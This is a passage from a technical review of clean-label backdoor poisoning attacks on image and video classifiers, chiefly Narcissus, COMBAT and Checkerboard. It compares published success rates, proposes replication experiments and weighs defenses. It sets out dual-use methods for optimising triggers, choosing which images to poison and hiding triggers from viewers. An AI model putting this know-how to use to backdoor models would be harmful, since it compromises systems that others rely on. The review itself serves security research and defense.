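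The choice of target class may also explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues targeted only the bird class, while the rerun targeted airplanes. Many airplane photographs show a plain sky, and a trigger optimized on them might work differently. Yu and colleagues also target class 0, airplanes, unless they say otherwise. If they did so in their Narcissus test, their 92% result shows that airplanes can be a workable target, though perhaps not with so few images.

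The attack's success may depend on how the surrogate was trained. Yang and colleagues say only that they used a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the victim model, which they regard as favorable to the attacks. If they trained it on CIFAR-10, it may have been so confident about the target class that the trigger search had little to improve. Zeng and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem. With 1,000 steps of trigger search, their success rate was 97.36% after five passes over the target-class images but 83.80% after fifteen, which they attribute to a surrogate that had already reduced the loss too far. Even their worst combination of steps and passes succeeded 70.63% of the time.

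The rerun also trained its victim model for less time, showing it a poisoned image 2,000 times instead of the original 5,000. This shorter training produced an equally accurate classifier and was long enough for the network to learn Checkerboard, but an optimized trigger might need more repetitions, which nobody has tested for Narcissus.

The original code or the rerun could also contain a mistake. For instance, if two programs scale pixel values differently, the same nominal budget gives triggers of different strength. Yang and colleagues say they used official code or published specifications for the attacks they reran, but their Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded no more often than chance errors would explain. It would be worth checking the trigger before drawing conclusions about the method.

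### Other groups' results for Narcissus

Several other groups have run Narcissus for their own comparisons. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results whose main settings are known, with Zeng and colleagues in the first row. For the test by Yu and colleagues, it shows the result with 500 images because the GenBound result beside it, 93%, also used 500.

| Tested by | Poisoned images | Training budget | Test strength | Success rate |
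|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 48/255 | 97.36% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 47.86% |
| Yu and colleagues | 500 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 50% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 2,500 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 89.09% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 0.53% |

These figures don't show a consistent relationship between the number of poisoned images and the attack success rate. Without amplification, one group got 47.86% with 25 images, while Yu and colleagues got 50% with 500. The 50% includes test images that already belonged to the target class. If the model classified all of those correctly, the rate for the other nine classes was about 44%. Using twenty times as many poisoned images should have helped, so differences between the groups' implementations or training procedures must have had a large effect too.

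Two further results fall in the middle. *Wicked Oddities* reports an average success rate of 56.16% over three attempts for the unmodified attack on a ResNet-18, and rates from 13.06% to 89.65% when its method chose which images to poison. An unlucky draw of 20 images could therefore greatly lower Narcissus's success rate, although Yang and colleagues averaged five runs. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning poisoned training data, tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. Cleaning reduced the success rate to 13.10%, which the paper describes as a substantial reduction, so the rate must have been much higher before cleaning.

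The independent results support the claim that Narcissus can plant a backdoor, and Huynh and colleagues show that 25 images can be enough for a partly successful one. These results don't establish that 25 images normally give a 97% success rate. That figure comes from a specific setup with a 16/255 training trigger, threefold amplification and one target class. The rerun with near-zero success changed all three at once, so it doesn't refute the figure. It does show that the attack can fail almost completely under a different setup, which the published ablations do not predict.

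### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could resolve most of this by running the attacks on shared code over a grid of settings. For CIFAR-10, a reasonable grid would include 5, 25, 100 and 500 poisoned images, training budgets of 4/255, 10/255 and 16/255, and all ten target classes. Five runs per combination would require 600 victim models per attack. Yu and colleagues trained one in two hours on a single graphics card, so 600 would take about 1,200 hours on one card, or a little over six days on eight.

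Testing amplified triggers would take almost no extra computation, because the researchers can test each finished model at several trigger strengths, from the training strength up to 48/255. They should report these strengths as absolute values, because the same amplification factor can produce triggers of very different strength. A factor of three, for example, gives 48/255 for a training budget of 16/255 but only 12/255 for a budget of 4/255.

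The code should hold everything else constant: the surrogate and its training data, the victim's training schedule, the scaling of pixel values and the test images used to calculate the success rate. Before the comparison begins, each attack's developers could check that their method runs as intended. The most useful first step would be for another group to repeat the 2022 Narcissus experiment exactly, to see whether the 97.36% result can be reproduced.

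It would take less compute to start from that experiment and change one setting at a time until it matches the 2026 rerun. Five of the changes require new victim models: the number of poisoned images, the training budget, the target class, the surrogate and the length of training. With five runs each, the original and the five changed versions need 30 models, or about 60 hours on one GPU. If success drops sharply when the surrogate changes, the attack has a weakness that the original ablations missed. If success stays high until the last step and the final version is still well above 0.53%, the problem is probably in the rerun's implementation.

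The full grid would still be necessary, because the settings probably interact. The COMBAT results suggest that a smaller budget may barely weaken the attack with 500 poisoned images but ruin it with 20. The grid also needs a row with no poisoned images, because a trigger optimized to look like the target class may fool a clean model when applied at 48/255.

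## Whether the poisoning or the trigger itself does the work

A trigger computed to resemble the target class might also work on an unpoisoned model. Universal adversarial perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2017, are fixed patterns that each cause such a model to misclassify many different images. If the Narcissus trigger acts as one, the poisoned images explain only part of the attack's success.

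### Patterns that work without poison

To send images to a chosen class $t$, an attacker looks for the pattern that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x \in D_s} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D_s$ contains images from other classes. Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, compute a backdoor trigger this way. They start with random noise and add it to images of one source class. They then repeatedly move every value in the pattern a small step in the direction that makes a surrogate more confident in the target class, clipping the result at 16/255.

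The Narcissus search has the same form as this one but uses birds instead of trucks. Both searches find the same pattern in a linear classifier, but their results can differ in a deep network, so the Narcissus trigger could be a strong universal perturbation, a weak one, or not one at all.

The classifier in the four-value example has never trained on a poisoned image, but its best trigger still raises the target margin of a truck image. At normal strength, the margin rises from $-0.8$ to $-0.4$ and the classifier still labels the image "truck", while at triple strength it rises to $+0.4$ and the label changes to "bird".

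Now suppose the attacker also poisons the training set and this adds ten times the trigger to the weights. The trigger's effect doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8 at normal strength and from 1.2 to 2.4 at triple strength. If we ignore the small change in the trucks' own margins, the poisoned classifier mislabels every truck whose margin was above $-2.4$ before the triple-strength trigger was added. The clean classifier already mislabels those above $-1.2$, so the poisoning is responsible only for the trucks between $-2.4$ and $-1.2$. The number of trucks in that range depends on the data.

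Measuring the poisoning's share requires a clean model with the same architecture and training procedure as the victim model. The researcher applies the same trigger to the same test images at the same strength and calculates

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}.$$

The strength has to match because a trigger can fail to fool a clean model at 16/255 but fool it at 48/255, as the truck example shows.

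### Clean-model tests of COMBAT and Checkerboard

COMBAT's triggers fooled even clean models most of the time until Huynh and colleagues added the avoidance loss. With that loss, the poisoning accounts for about 91 percentage points of the success rate on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues tested Checkerboard on clean models at the training strength and at 1.5 times that strength. On CIFAR-10, the clean model classified 5.20% and 5.18% of triggered images as airplane, the target class. That is about eight times the 0.65% that the model's ordinary errors would produce if spread evenly over the wrong classes, so the pattern may push a few images toward "airplane". On the other three datasets, the rate never exceeded 0.08%. These tests don't cover the twofold amplification that Yang and colleagues used against transformers.

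The checkerboard's effect on a clean model can also be bounded without testing one, because the pattern is the same for every target class and a clean model gives each triggered image only one label. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, of which 9,000 count toward the success rate for any one target. Even if the pattern made a clean model misclassify all 10,000, the ten success rates would add up to only $10{,}000/9{,}000$, or 111%, an average of 11.1% per target. After poisoning, the average was 93.04%, so the poisoning accounts for at least 81 of those percentage points.

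This argument doesn't apply to Narcissus, because the attacker computes a new trigger for each target class. But a researcher could run a similar experiment by computing a trigger for birds and adding it to 25 cat images, still labeled "cat". A model trained with these images should classify trucks with the trigger as cats if the poisoning causes the misclassification, or as birds if the trigger pattern itself does.

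### What the Narcissus figures measure

Zeng and colleagues list attack success rates on clean models of 0.44% for CIFAR-10, 0.00% for PubFig and 0.13% for Tiny-ImageNet. They don't state which trigger they applied to these models, or at what strength, so it is unclear whether the low rates mean that the attacks succeed almost entirely because of the poisoning. Their table compares eight attacks with several different triggers but has only one clean-model figure per dataset. The same 0.44% appears again in a later comparison of triggers restricted to smooth patterns.

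The figures are also close to what the clean models would score with no trigger at all:

| Dataset | Clean model's error rate | Errors per wrong class, if spread evenly | Reported clean-model success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.41% | 0.49% | 0.44% |
| PubFig | 6.36% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.18% | 0.18% | 0.13% |

It seems likely that Zeng and colleagues measured these rates on the three clean models without a trigger, or with one other than the Narcissus trigger at 48/255. If they did use that trigger, it had no visible effect on the clean models. That would be odd, because it was designed to raise the target class's score and they expect it to push any input toward that class. In a separate experiment on a defense, they trained an unpoisoned network alongside two poisoned ones but entered "NA" for its success rate.

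Other groups' results provide indirect evidence that the poisoning contributes. When Huynh and colleagues ran Narcissus with 2,500 poisoned images instead of 25, its success rate rose by 41 percentage points even though they used a weaker trigger. A weaker trigger should do less on its own, so the increase almost certainly comes from the extra poisoned images. The comparison doesn't show how much poisoning contributes when only 25 images are used.

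In the 20-image rerun by Yang and colleagues, Narcissus almost never succeeded with a trigger strength of 10/255 or 15/255, even on a poisoned model. If they computed the trigger correctly, it has almost no effect by itself at these strengths. The original attack used a much stronger trigger at test time, and no published test of Narcissus on a clean model clearly covers that strength. We therefore don't know how much of the 97.36% comes from the trigger alone.

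The physical demonstration has the same gap, because Zeng and colleagues tested each patch only on the model trained on it. Testing the optimized patch on the model trained on white squares would have been a simple way to check whether the patch needed any poisoning to work.

### An earlier attack on video models

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) used a universal adversarial perturbation as a clean-label trigger two years before Narcissus. They attacked models that recognize actions, such as biking or skiing, in short clips. Label-consistent poisoning failed on these models. On UCF-101, which has 101 action classes, it succeeded 1.1% of the time when they poisoned 30% of the target class.

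Their attacker knows the victim model's architecture and has its training data, which the attacker uses to train a clean model. The trigger is a small square in the bottom right corner of every frame. Over 2,000 steps, the attacker adjusts the square's pixels on randomly chosen clips from all the non-target classes, until the clean model assigns clips with the square to the target class. The attacker then alters some target-class clips to make their content harder to recognize, as Turner and colleagues did with images, and adds the square to them.

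In the main tests, the square covered 20 by 20 pixels of a 224 by 224 frame, or 0.8% of the picture. Zhao and colleagues again poisoned 30% of the target class, which was about 30 clips, or 0.3% of the UCF-101 training set. Across ten target classes, the attack succeeded 70.2% to 91.3% of the time against I3D, a video network they had pretrained on other clips.

They compared three kinds of trigger on UCF-101, with and without the changes that make a clip harder to recognize:

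| Trigger | Success, content unchanged | Success, content altered toward another class |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random square | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Optimized square | 61.1% | 82.2% |

The choice of pattern clearly matters. But Zhao and colleagues tested all three triggers on poisoned models and report no result for the optimized square on a clean model. That test would have been especially useful because they computed the square to fool a clean model with the victim's own architecture.

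Other results from Zhao and colleagues show that the training data mattered too. With the same kind of trigger, altering the content of the poisoned clips raised the success rate from 61.1% to 82.2%. The attack worked more than 60% of the time when between 20% and 70% of the target class carried the trigger, but almost never when the whole class did. They suspect that a model with few clean examples of the class stops learning the class's natural features, which the trigger imitates, and relies on something more conspicuous.

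In another test, however, poisoning many clips was evidently not enough when the trigger didn't suit the network. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target class, then trained one network on the clips' colors and another on their optical flow, the estimated motion between frames. The attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the color network and 15.2% on the motion network. They attribute the gap to having computed the trigger for color images.

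Zhao and colleagues also report a 68.1% success rate with 0.001% of the entire dataset poisoned. By their own counts, 30 clips are about 0.3% of the dataset, so 0.001% would be a tenth of a clip. If that figure were right, the model would effectively be clean, and the trigger alone would explain most of the attack's success. They more likely wrote the fraction 0.001 as a percentage and meant 0.1%, or about ten clips.

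The trigger in this work is a square whose pixels the attacker optimizes to activate the target class, so it doesn't fit Zeng and colleagues' description of the work as poisoning with an arbitrary trigger. Narcissus changed the information an attacker needs to compute the trigger, which no longer includes the victim's images from other classes.

### When a trigger is a natural feature

If clean data already teaches a network to respond to a trigger, a backdoor is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. Khaddaj and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that defenders can't tell backdoor triggers apart from natural features without making further assumptions about the data.

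Two training sets could be identical, each with 25 pictures of birds behind a faint mesh, even if an attacker added the mesh to the pictures in the first set and a photographer took those in the second through aviary wire. Training on either set produces the same model, and a detector that examines only the images, the labels and the model must give the same result for both. To call the first set poisoned and the second clean, a defender has to assume something about what natural pictures look like or how attackers behave.

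For some triggers, a plausible assumption is easy to find. For example, real photos of birds don't all have the same black-and-white square in one corner. Checkerboard is based on the assumption that neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. A defender can use that assumption too.

When a trigger is built from target-class features, a defender can no longer make the natural assumption that the trigger is unrelated to the class. In the abstract of the published version, Zeng and colleagues say the features in their trigger are as persistent as the target class's original features, and conclude that trying to remove the trigger hurts the model's accuracy first. A defender could still look for other signs, such as unnatural fine detail, but couldn't treat every feature that strongly indicates "bird" as suspicious.

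This account is hard to reconcile with clean-model success rates near zero. If the trigger contained features as important as a bird's own, a clean model should classify at least some trucks that carry it at triple strength as birds. Perhaps the features count as evidence for "bird" only when the rest of the image already resembles one, and poisoning teaches the network to use them in other images. Testing a clean model at 48/255 would help decide between these possibilities.

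A defender with enough trusted data can also train a clean reference model on it. If a candidate pattern makes the suspect model classify trucks as birds but doesn't have that effect on the reference model, the suspect model probably learned that response from the untrusted data. This comparison should expose COMBAT or Checkerboard once the defender has found the trigger, because clean models barely respond to either. It would miss a trigger that works on both models.

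### Why the cause matters to a defender

An attacker may not care which explanation is correct, because a trigger that already fools clean models needs no poisoning, and one that doesn't can still work after poisoning. Lederer and colleagues point out that universal perturbations often lose much of their effect on networks other than the one used to compute them. Adding poisoning lets the attacker strengthen a victim model's response to such a trigger, even if they can't inspect the model.

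Silent Killer combines an optimized trigger with gradient matching, the method behind Sleeper Agent. The attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and tries to make the victim model classify images from one source class as the target class. The table compares a basic version of Sleeper Agent, which uses an arbitrary patch, with two versions of Silent Killer. In each case the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim model.

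| Trigger | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary patch (basic Sleeper Agent) | 57.42% | 15.00% | 25.25% |
| Optimized patch | 95.92% | 41.68% | 97.35% |
| Optimized image-wide pattern, up to 16/255 | 89.85% | 97.91% | 97.86% |

Optimizing the patch raised the success rate by 27 to 72 percentage points. The attacker benefits whether the new patch fools clean models or only makes the poisoning more effective. All the models in the table are poisoned, so its results don't separate the two effects. Lederer and colleagues also tested their trigger without poisoning, but they present those results only as lines in a graph.

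Filtering the training data can remove only the part of a trigger's success that comes from poisoning. Suppose a trigger succeeds 97% of the time on the poisoned model and 60% on a clean one. A perfect filter, which removes every poisoned image and nothing else, would still leave a success rate of about 60%. A defender who didn't know the clean-model rate might blame the filter and discard thousands of good images looking for poison that was already gone. To lower the rate further, the defender would have to make the network less sensitive to small changes or check the inputs it receives after training.

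Zhao and colleagues tested such a filter, called spectral signatures, which looks for training examples with unusual internal features. It removed 28 of the 30 poisoned clips in the target class and two of the 71 clean ones. They don't report how often the trigger still worked after retraining on the filtered data. If their trigger square fools models trained without poison, removing almost all the poison could have barely weakened the attack.

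The same uncertainty affects the cleaning result for Narcissus in *SAGE*, where the attack still succeeded 13.10% of the time after cleaning. Those successes could come from poisoned images that the method missed or from the trigger's effect on even a clean model, and only the trigger's effect would remain after a perfect cleaning.

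## What the attacker must know about the data and the model

An attacker who contributes a few photographs to a large dataset usually can't see the rest of it. Whether they can still plant a backdoor depends on what they know about the images of the target class, the images of the other classes, the general task, and the victim model's architecture. Some attackers compute the trigger from target-class images, while others need those images only to carry a trigger they already have.

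| Attack | Target-class images | Images of other classes | General task | Victim's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | To compute the trigger and to carry it | None from the victim's dataset, but public images of a similar kind | Needed to choose the public images | Not needed in tests on convolutional networks |
| COMBAT | To compute the trigger and to carry it | The victim's other classes, to train all three networks | The exact list of classes | Not needed in most tests, but the attack did poorly on one transformer |
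| GenBound | To compute the trigger and to carry it | Needed to train the classifier that supplies the adversarial noise | The exact list of classes | Not needed in tests on three architectures |
| Checkerboard | Only to carry the trigger | None | Only that the images are photographs, and their size | Not needed, but the attack was weaker on transformers |

The Checkerboard attack requires images of the target class, from 20 on CIFAR-10 to 40% of the class on ImageNet-100, although Yang and colleagues describe its trigger design as data-independent. The attacker also has to know the image size the victim trains on, because shrinking an image averages neighboring pixels and can erase a pattern that alternates between them.

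COMBAT requires the most knowledge of the victim's data, but this isn't a disadvantage if the attacker sells or publishes the entire dataset, as Huynh and colleagues assume, because that attacker already has every image. Someone who contributes only their own photographs couldn't use COMBAT unless public images could stand in for the missing classes. Narcissus uses public images this way, but Huynh and colleagues don't report trying it with COMBAT.

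### The public images behind Narcissus

Zeng and colleagues present Narcissus as the first clean-label backdoor that requires only training data from the target class. But the attacker also needs a public dataset to train the surrogate. Zeng and colleagues say this dataset has no classes in common with the victim's.

The class lists don't support the claim that the public data shares no classes with the attacked dataset. The attack on CIFAR-10 used Tiny-ImageNet as public data, which has no class called "bird" but does have king penguins, albatrosses and geese, as well as tabby cats, golden retrievers, bullfrogs and sports cars. The surrogate therefore trained on pictures of at least five of CIFAR-10's ten classes, including the target class. *Wicked Oddities* uses the same two datasets and also reports no overlap between their labels, which is correct only if "bird" and "albatross" count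 as different classes.

For the attack on Tiny-ImageNet, which used Caltech-256 as its public dataset, the class names alone contradict the claim. Both datasets have classes for goldfish, geese, school buses and teapots. The target class was "bullfrog", and Caltech-256 has classes for frogs and toads. The face datasets are harder to check because CelebA identifies people by number, so comparing names can't show whether it includes any of PubFig's public figures.

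The overlap matters because Zeng and colleagues argue that the trigger depends little on the classes the attacker can't see. A surrogate that can tell penguins from cats, dogs, frogs and cars has learned much of what a CIFAR-10 classifier has to learn, so the attack's success with it is weak evidence that the attack works when the other classes are unfamiliar to the surrogate.

If the attack relies on overlap between the surrogate's training classes and the victim's, this may not help a victim who classifies common objects, since a real attacker can also download Tiny-ImageNet. It matters more for specialized tasks, such as sorting a manufacturer's parts, where no public dataset may contain anything similar. Researchers could test the effect by removing the overlapping classes and retraining the surrogate. They could also compare bird and airplane as target classes, because Tiny-ImageNet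 has several kinds of bird but no airplanes.

### How much the surrogate must learn about the target class

The Narcissus attacker trains the surrogate on the public images, then briefly on target-class images. Zeng and colleagues varied the length of this second stage and the number of steps in the trigger search. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, averaged over three runs.

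| Search steps | No training on birds | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70.63% | 90.60% | 77.17% | 79.37% | 90.51% |
| 300 | 75.32% | 91.52% | 90.13% | 87.83% | 88.48% |
| 500 | 81.63% | 95.36% | 96.04% | 87.67% | 89.10% |
| 1,000 | 85.88% | 90.61% | 97.36% | 85.74% | 83.80% |

The first column of results shows that the attack can work well even if the surrogate has never trained on the victim's bird photographs. But the trigger search still used those photographs, so the attack wasn't tested without access to them. It is also unclear which output represented "bird" in the search. The search has to raise that output's score, but a network trained only on Tiny-ImageNet has no general bird class. The researchers may have used one of its narrower bird classes or added an untrained output.

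One round of training on birds raised the success rate at every number of search steps. Five rounds gave the best result, 97.36%, and longer training usually lowered the rate. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the surrogate's loss already being too low. The loss could fall quickly because this stage uses only pictures of birds, so the network can reduce it by classifying every image as "bird".

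The pattern is irregular. With 150 search steps, 15 rounds of training gave a trigger 13 percentage points better than five rounds did. After 15 rounds of training, the longest search gave the weakest trigger, although Zeng and colleagues conclude that a longer search can produce stronger ones. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since there were only three runs per setting.

Choosing the best setting also takes knowledge the attacker isn't supposed to have. The main CIFAR-10 result, 97.36%, is the highest of the 20 in the table, which average 86.7%. Zeng and colleagues identified the best setting by attacking models trained on all of CIFAR-10. An attacker who has only bird images can't do this, although they could rehearse on a public dataset. The advantage from this tuning may be small, because Zeng and colleagues also used five rounds for PubFig and Tiny-ImageNet, where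 the attack worked well.

### Few or unrepresentative target-class images

The attacker may have far more data than the few images they poison. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues added the trigger to 25 bird photographs, but they computed it from the class's 5,000 training images. Someone who contributed 25 photographs would not normally see the other 4,975. They could collect more bird photographs elsewhere, but those might differ from the victim's in lighting, background or species.

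Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker's examples are representative of the class, and their ablations don't vary the number or source of these examples. If the class is "bird" and all of the attacker's photographs show sparrows at one garden feeder, a pattern that raises the surrogate's confidence on them might exploit the green background. That pattern would be little use against a model trained on ostriches and gulls. Face recognition is easier to attack in this respect, because attackers can take as many pictures of their own face as they like.

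In the closest published test, from *Wicked Oddities*, the attacker could see only part of CIFAR-10's airplane class and chose unusual images to poison, by a method explained below. The trigger was SIG, the fixed wave introduced by Barni and colleagues, and the poison rate was 5%.

| Share of the class the attacker could see | Random images | Chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.27% | 68.92% |
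| 50% | 43.37% | 70.65% |
| 100% | 50.28% | 76.35% |

The attacker did only about 7 percentage points worse without access to four-fifths of the class. But SIG doesn't have to be computed from images, so the experiment tests how well the attacker can choose from a smaller set, not how well Narcissus would compute a trigger from one. The remaining fifth of the class also still contained 1,000 images from the same collection as the rest.

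The same study attacked traffic-sign classes of different sizes, poisoning 10% of each. With images selected using the method, the success rate was 57.12% for a class of 1,500 images, 24.36% for one of 300 and 27.75% for one of 150. The smaller classes had both fewer poisoned images and fewer images to choose from, so the results don't separate the two effects.

### A surrogate with a different architecture

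Zeng and colleagues tested three convolutional networks as surrogate and victim in every combination. Each of the nine attacks used 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | GoogLeNet surrogate | EfficientNet-B0 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.36% | 99.50% | 82.05% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.55% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.97% | 100.00% | 87.82% |

Matching the victim's architecture gave no consistent advantage. Against an EfficientNet-B0 victim, a trigger computed on another EfficientNet-B0 did worse than one computed on either of the other networks. GoogLeNet was the best surrogate for every victim, though it tied once with EfficientNet-B0, and it was also the most accurate on the ordinary task. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise using the most accurate architecture available as the surrogate. That is plausible, but three architectures are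 too few to establish that more accurate surrogates produce better triggers.

In a separate test of a defense, their ResNet-18 trigger also succeeded 100% of the time on a fourth convolutional network, WideResNet-16-1, before the defense's final stage. All this evidence comes from one dataset and one target class. None of the victims was a transformer, the type of network on which COMBAT did worst and Checkerboard was also less effective. So the attacker doesn't need to know which common convolutional network the victim will use, but may still need to know that it is convolutional.

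### Choosing images with knowledge of one class

An attacker who sees every image in the target class but can poison only a few can choose the best ones. *Wicked Oddities* (ICLR 2025) selects images that will be hard for a network to recognize, such as an airplane that is half hidden or photographed from an odd angle.

The difficulty is that "hard to recognize" depends on the other classes, which the attacker can't see. The main method avoids this by using a public pretrained network to turn every target-class image into a list of features. It then measures how far each image is from its closest neighbors in the same class:

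$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\|z\|\,\|z_i\|}\right).$$

$z$ is the feature list of image $x$, and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the feature lists of its $k$ nearest neighbors, with $k = 50$ in the main experiments. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature lists point in the same direction. An ordinary airplane image whose neighbors have an average similarity to it of 0.9 scores 0.1, while an unusual one with an average of 0.6 scores 0.4. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores.

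This score correlates only moderately (0.50 for CIFAR-10's airplanes) with a standard measure of difficulty that requires training on all the classes. An alternative method trains a surrogate to separate the target class from public images and selects the target-class images with the highest loss.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim model and 250 poisoned airplane images, which is 5% of the class. Supervised features come from a network trained on labeled ImageNet pictures, and self-supervised features come from one trained without labels.

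| Trigger | Random images | Self-supervised features | Supervised features | Surrogate trained on public images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 30.81% | 86.24% | 90.01% | 82.34% |
| Blend | 28.94% | 44.64% | 47.68% | 42.99% |
| SIG | 50.28% | 76.35% | 81.65% | 72.93% |

Choosing the images added 14 to 59 percentage points without any change to the trigger. The pretrained networks did better than the surrogate, and the attacker didn't have to train them. But the attacker still relied on outside data, because someone else had trained the supervised network, a public model, on more than a million labeled photographs.

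The gains were smaller on traffic signs, which look less like the pictures in the public datasets. Self-supervised features raised SIG's success rate from 47.63% to 54.85% with 5% of the class poisoned and a ResNet-18 victim. Another surrogate, which kept the public images in 200 separate classes, sometimes did worse than random choice. It lowered the success rates of Blend and SIG against VGG19 at every poison rate tested.

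Selection also failed to make an arbitrary trigger efficient on faces. When the attacker used SIG to poison half of one person's photographs in PubFig, about 160 images, self-supervised selection raised the success rate from 29.31% to 62.09%. Zeng and colleagues needed three images with Narcissus, although they used a different person and a larger set of classes.

### Choosing images for an optimized trigger

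The attacker can also combine selection with Narcissus by choosing which images carry the computed trigger. *Wicked Oddities* compared easy, random and hard images on two datasets. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a different selection rule and only two images in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*.

| Test of Narcissus | Poisoned images | Easy images | Random images | Hard images |
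|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wicked Oddities*, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 13.06% | 56.16% | 89.65% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, Tiny-ImageNet | not given | 1.88% | 90.40% | 95.78% |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 | not tested | 46.11% | 96.12% |

The Tiny-ImageNet result for random images is close to the 85.81% that Zeng and colleagues reported, and is one of the better signs that other researchers can reproduce the attack. Hard images added little there because random ones already worked so well.

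The results for easy images also help show how much of the attack's success comes from the trigger alone, which the missing clean-model tests left open. If each comparison used the same trigger at the same strength, only the choice of poisoned images can explain the difference between 1.88% and 95.78%. A model trained with easy poisoned images should respond to the trigger at least as much as a model trained with none. The trigger alone would then succeed no more than about 2% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet and 13% on CIFAR-10, so the poisoning must account for most of the attack's success. This evidence is indirect but more informative than the original clean-model figures, since *Wicked Oddities* describes its random-image version as the unmodified attack.

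Easy images do so badly because the trigger competes with the image in Narcissus, as it does in the older attacks. Even with a trigger aligned with the target class, the attack evidently still needs images that are hard for the network to classify.

### Choosing images with the full training set

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the original training set. The attacker trains a network on it and counts each image's forgetting events, which occur when the network misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly. Earlier researchers had used this count to choose images. Wu and colleagues add category diversity, which accounts for the classes the network mistakes an image for.

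For each wrong class $m$, let $N_m$ be the number of times the network mistook any target-class image for that class. One version of their rule gives the class a weight and then scores each image $x$:

$$c_m = 1 - \frac{\log(1+N_m)}{\sum_j \log(1+N_j)}, \qquad S(x) = \sum_m c_m\, n_m(x),$$

where $n_m(x)$ is the number of times the network mistook $x$ itself for class $m$. Suppose the network mistakes airplanes for birds 90 times and for ships 9 times, and never for anything else. The weights of those two classes are about 0.34 and 0.66. An airplane mistaken for a ship three times scores 1.99, while one mistaken for a bird three times scores 1.01. The rule therefore favors images with unusual mistakes, so that the poisoned set isn't made up entirely of airplanes that look like birds.

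Other versions replace the logarithm with functions that grow faster and so penalize common mistakes more heavily. The table gives the success rates for random choice, for forgetting events alone, and for the best of the four versions.

| Dataset and trigger | Target-class poison rate | Random images | Forgetting events | Best combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 10% | 37.24% | 71.74% | 82.13% |
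| CIFAR-10, Blend | 10% | 53.41% | 71.05% | 84.88% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 20% | 7.49% | 59.39% | 80.48% |
| CIFAR-100, Blend | 20% | 40.48% | 63.11% | 73.48% |

Most of the improvement over random choice comes from forgetting events. The extra gain from category diversity is less certain, because the last column shows the best of several rules, picked after seeing the results. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, another version reached only 68.65%, less than forgetting events alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two measures still depends largely on trial and error. Across nine CIFAR-100 target classes, one combined rule changed BadNets' success rate by between −2 and +21 percentage points compared with forgetting events alone.

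They also adjust the trigger and the choice of images together. They choose images that make the trigger less visible, such as those with a dark corner that hides a black patch, and strengthen the trigger in the blue channel, where people are less likely to notice it. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, choosing hard images and changing the colors raised BadNets' success rate from 20.47% to 86.15%. Also requiring the images to hide the trigger well reduced this to 77.67%, since the images that best hide a trigger aren't always the most effective for training the model to respond to it.

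For Narcissus, Wu and colleagues changed only the selection of images. Their 96.12% came from poisoning two images, or 0.04% of the target class. They give few details about this test, and with only two images, the results of random selection could vary widely. Even so, their random result is hard to reconcile with the rerun by Yang and colleagues, in which Narcissus succeeded 0.53% of the time with 20 images. Both experiments targeted airplanes, so the choice of target class alone is unlikely to explain the failure in the rerun.

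The two-image result also loses the main advantage of Narcissus, because the attacker needs data from the victim's other classes to choose which images to poison. The 25-image test in *Wicked Oddities* is the relevant comparison for an attacker who sees only the target class. Even that attacker must have many more images than they poison, because the 25 are selected from a larger set.

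## Whether fine-tuning and model repair remove the backdoor

Once a model has trained on poisoned images, the backdoor is in its weights, and deleting the images does not remove it. The defender has to train a new model or repair the old one. The usual repair is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the suspect model a little further on a small set of trusted, clean images in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger.

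Fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor. Many developers start from a network that someone else trained on a large public dataset and fine-tune it on their own images, some of which an attacker may have poisoned.

### Pruning and unlearning a Narcissus model

Zeng and colleagues tried to repair a CIFAR-10 model trained with 25 Narcissus images. It classified 95.34% of clean images correctly, and the trigger succeeded 97.10% of the time.

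Fine-pruning, one of the repairs, removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images, since some of these may respond only to the trigger. It then fine-tunes the network on clean images to restore any lost accuracy. With 1,000 clean images, this lowered the attack success rate to between 90.8% and 96.5%, depending on the settings. The best result came from 30 rounds of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, which left clean accuracy at 95.0%. At any higher learning rate, the model did no better than random guessing. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the trigger activates much the same neurons as real birds do, so pruning inactive neurons would miss them.

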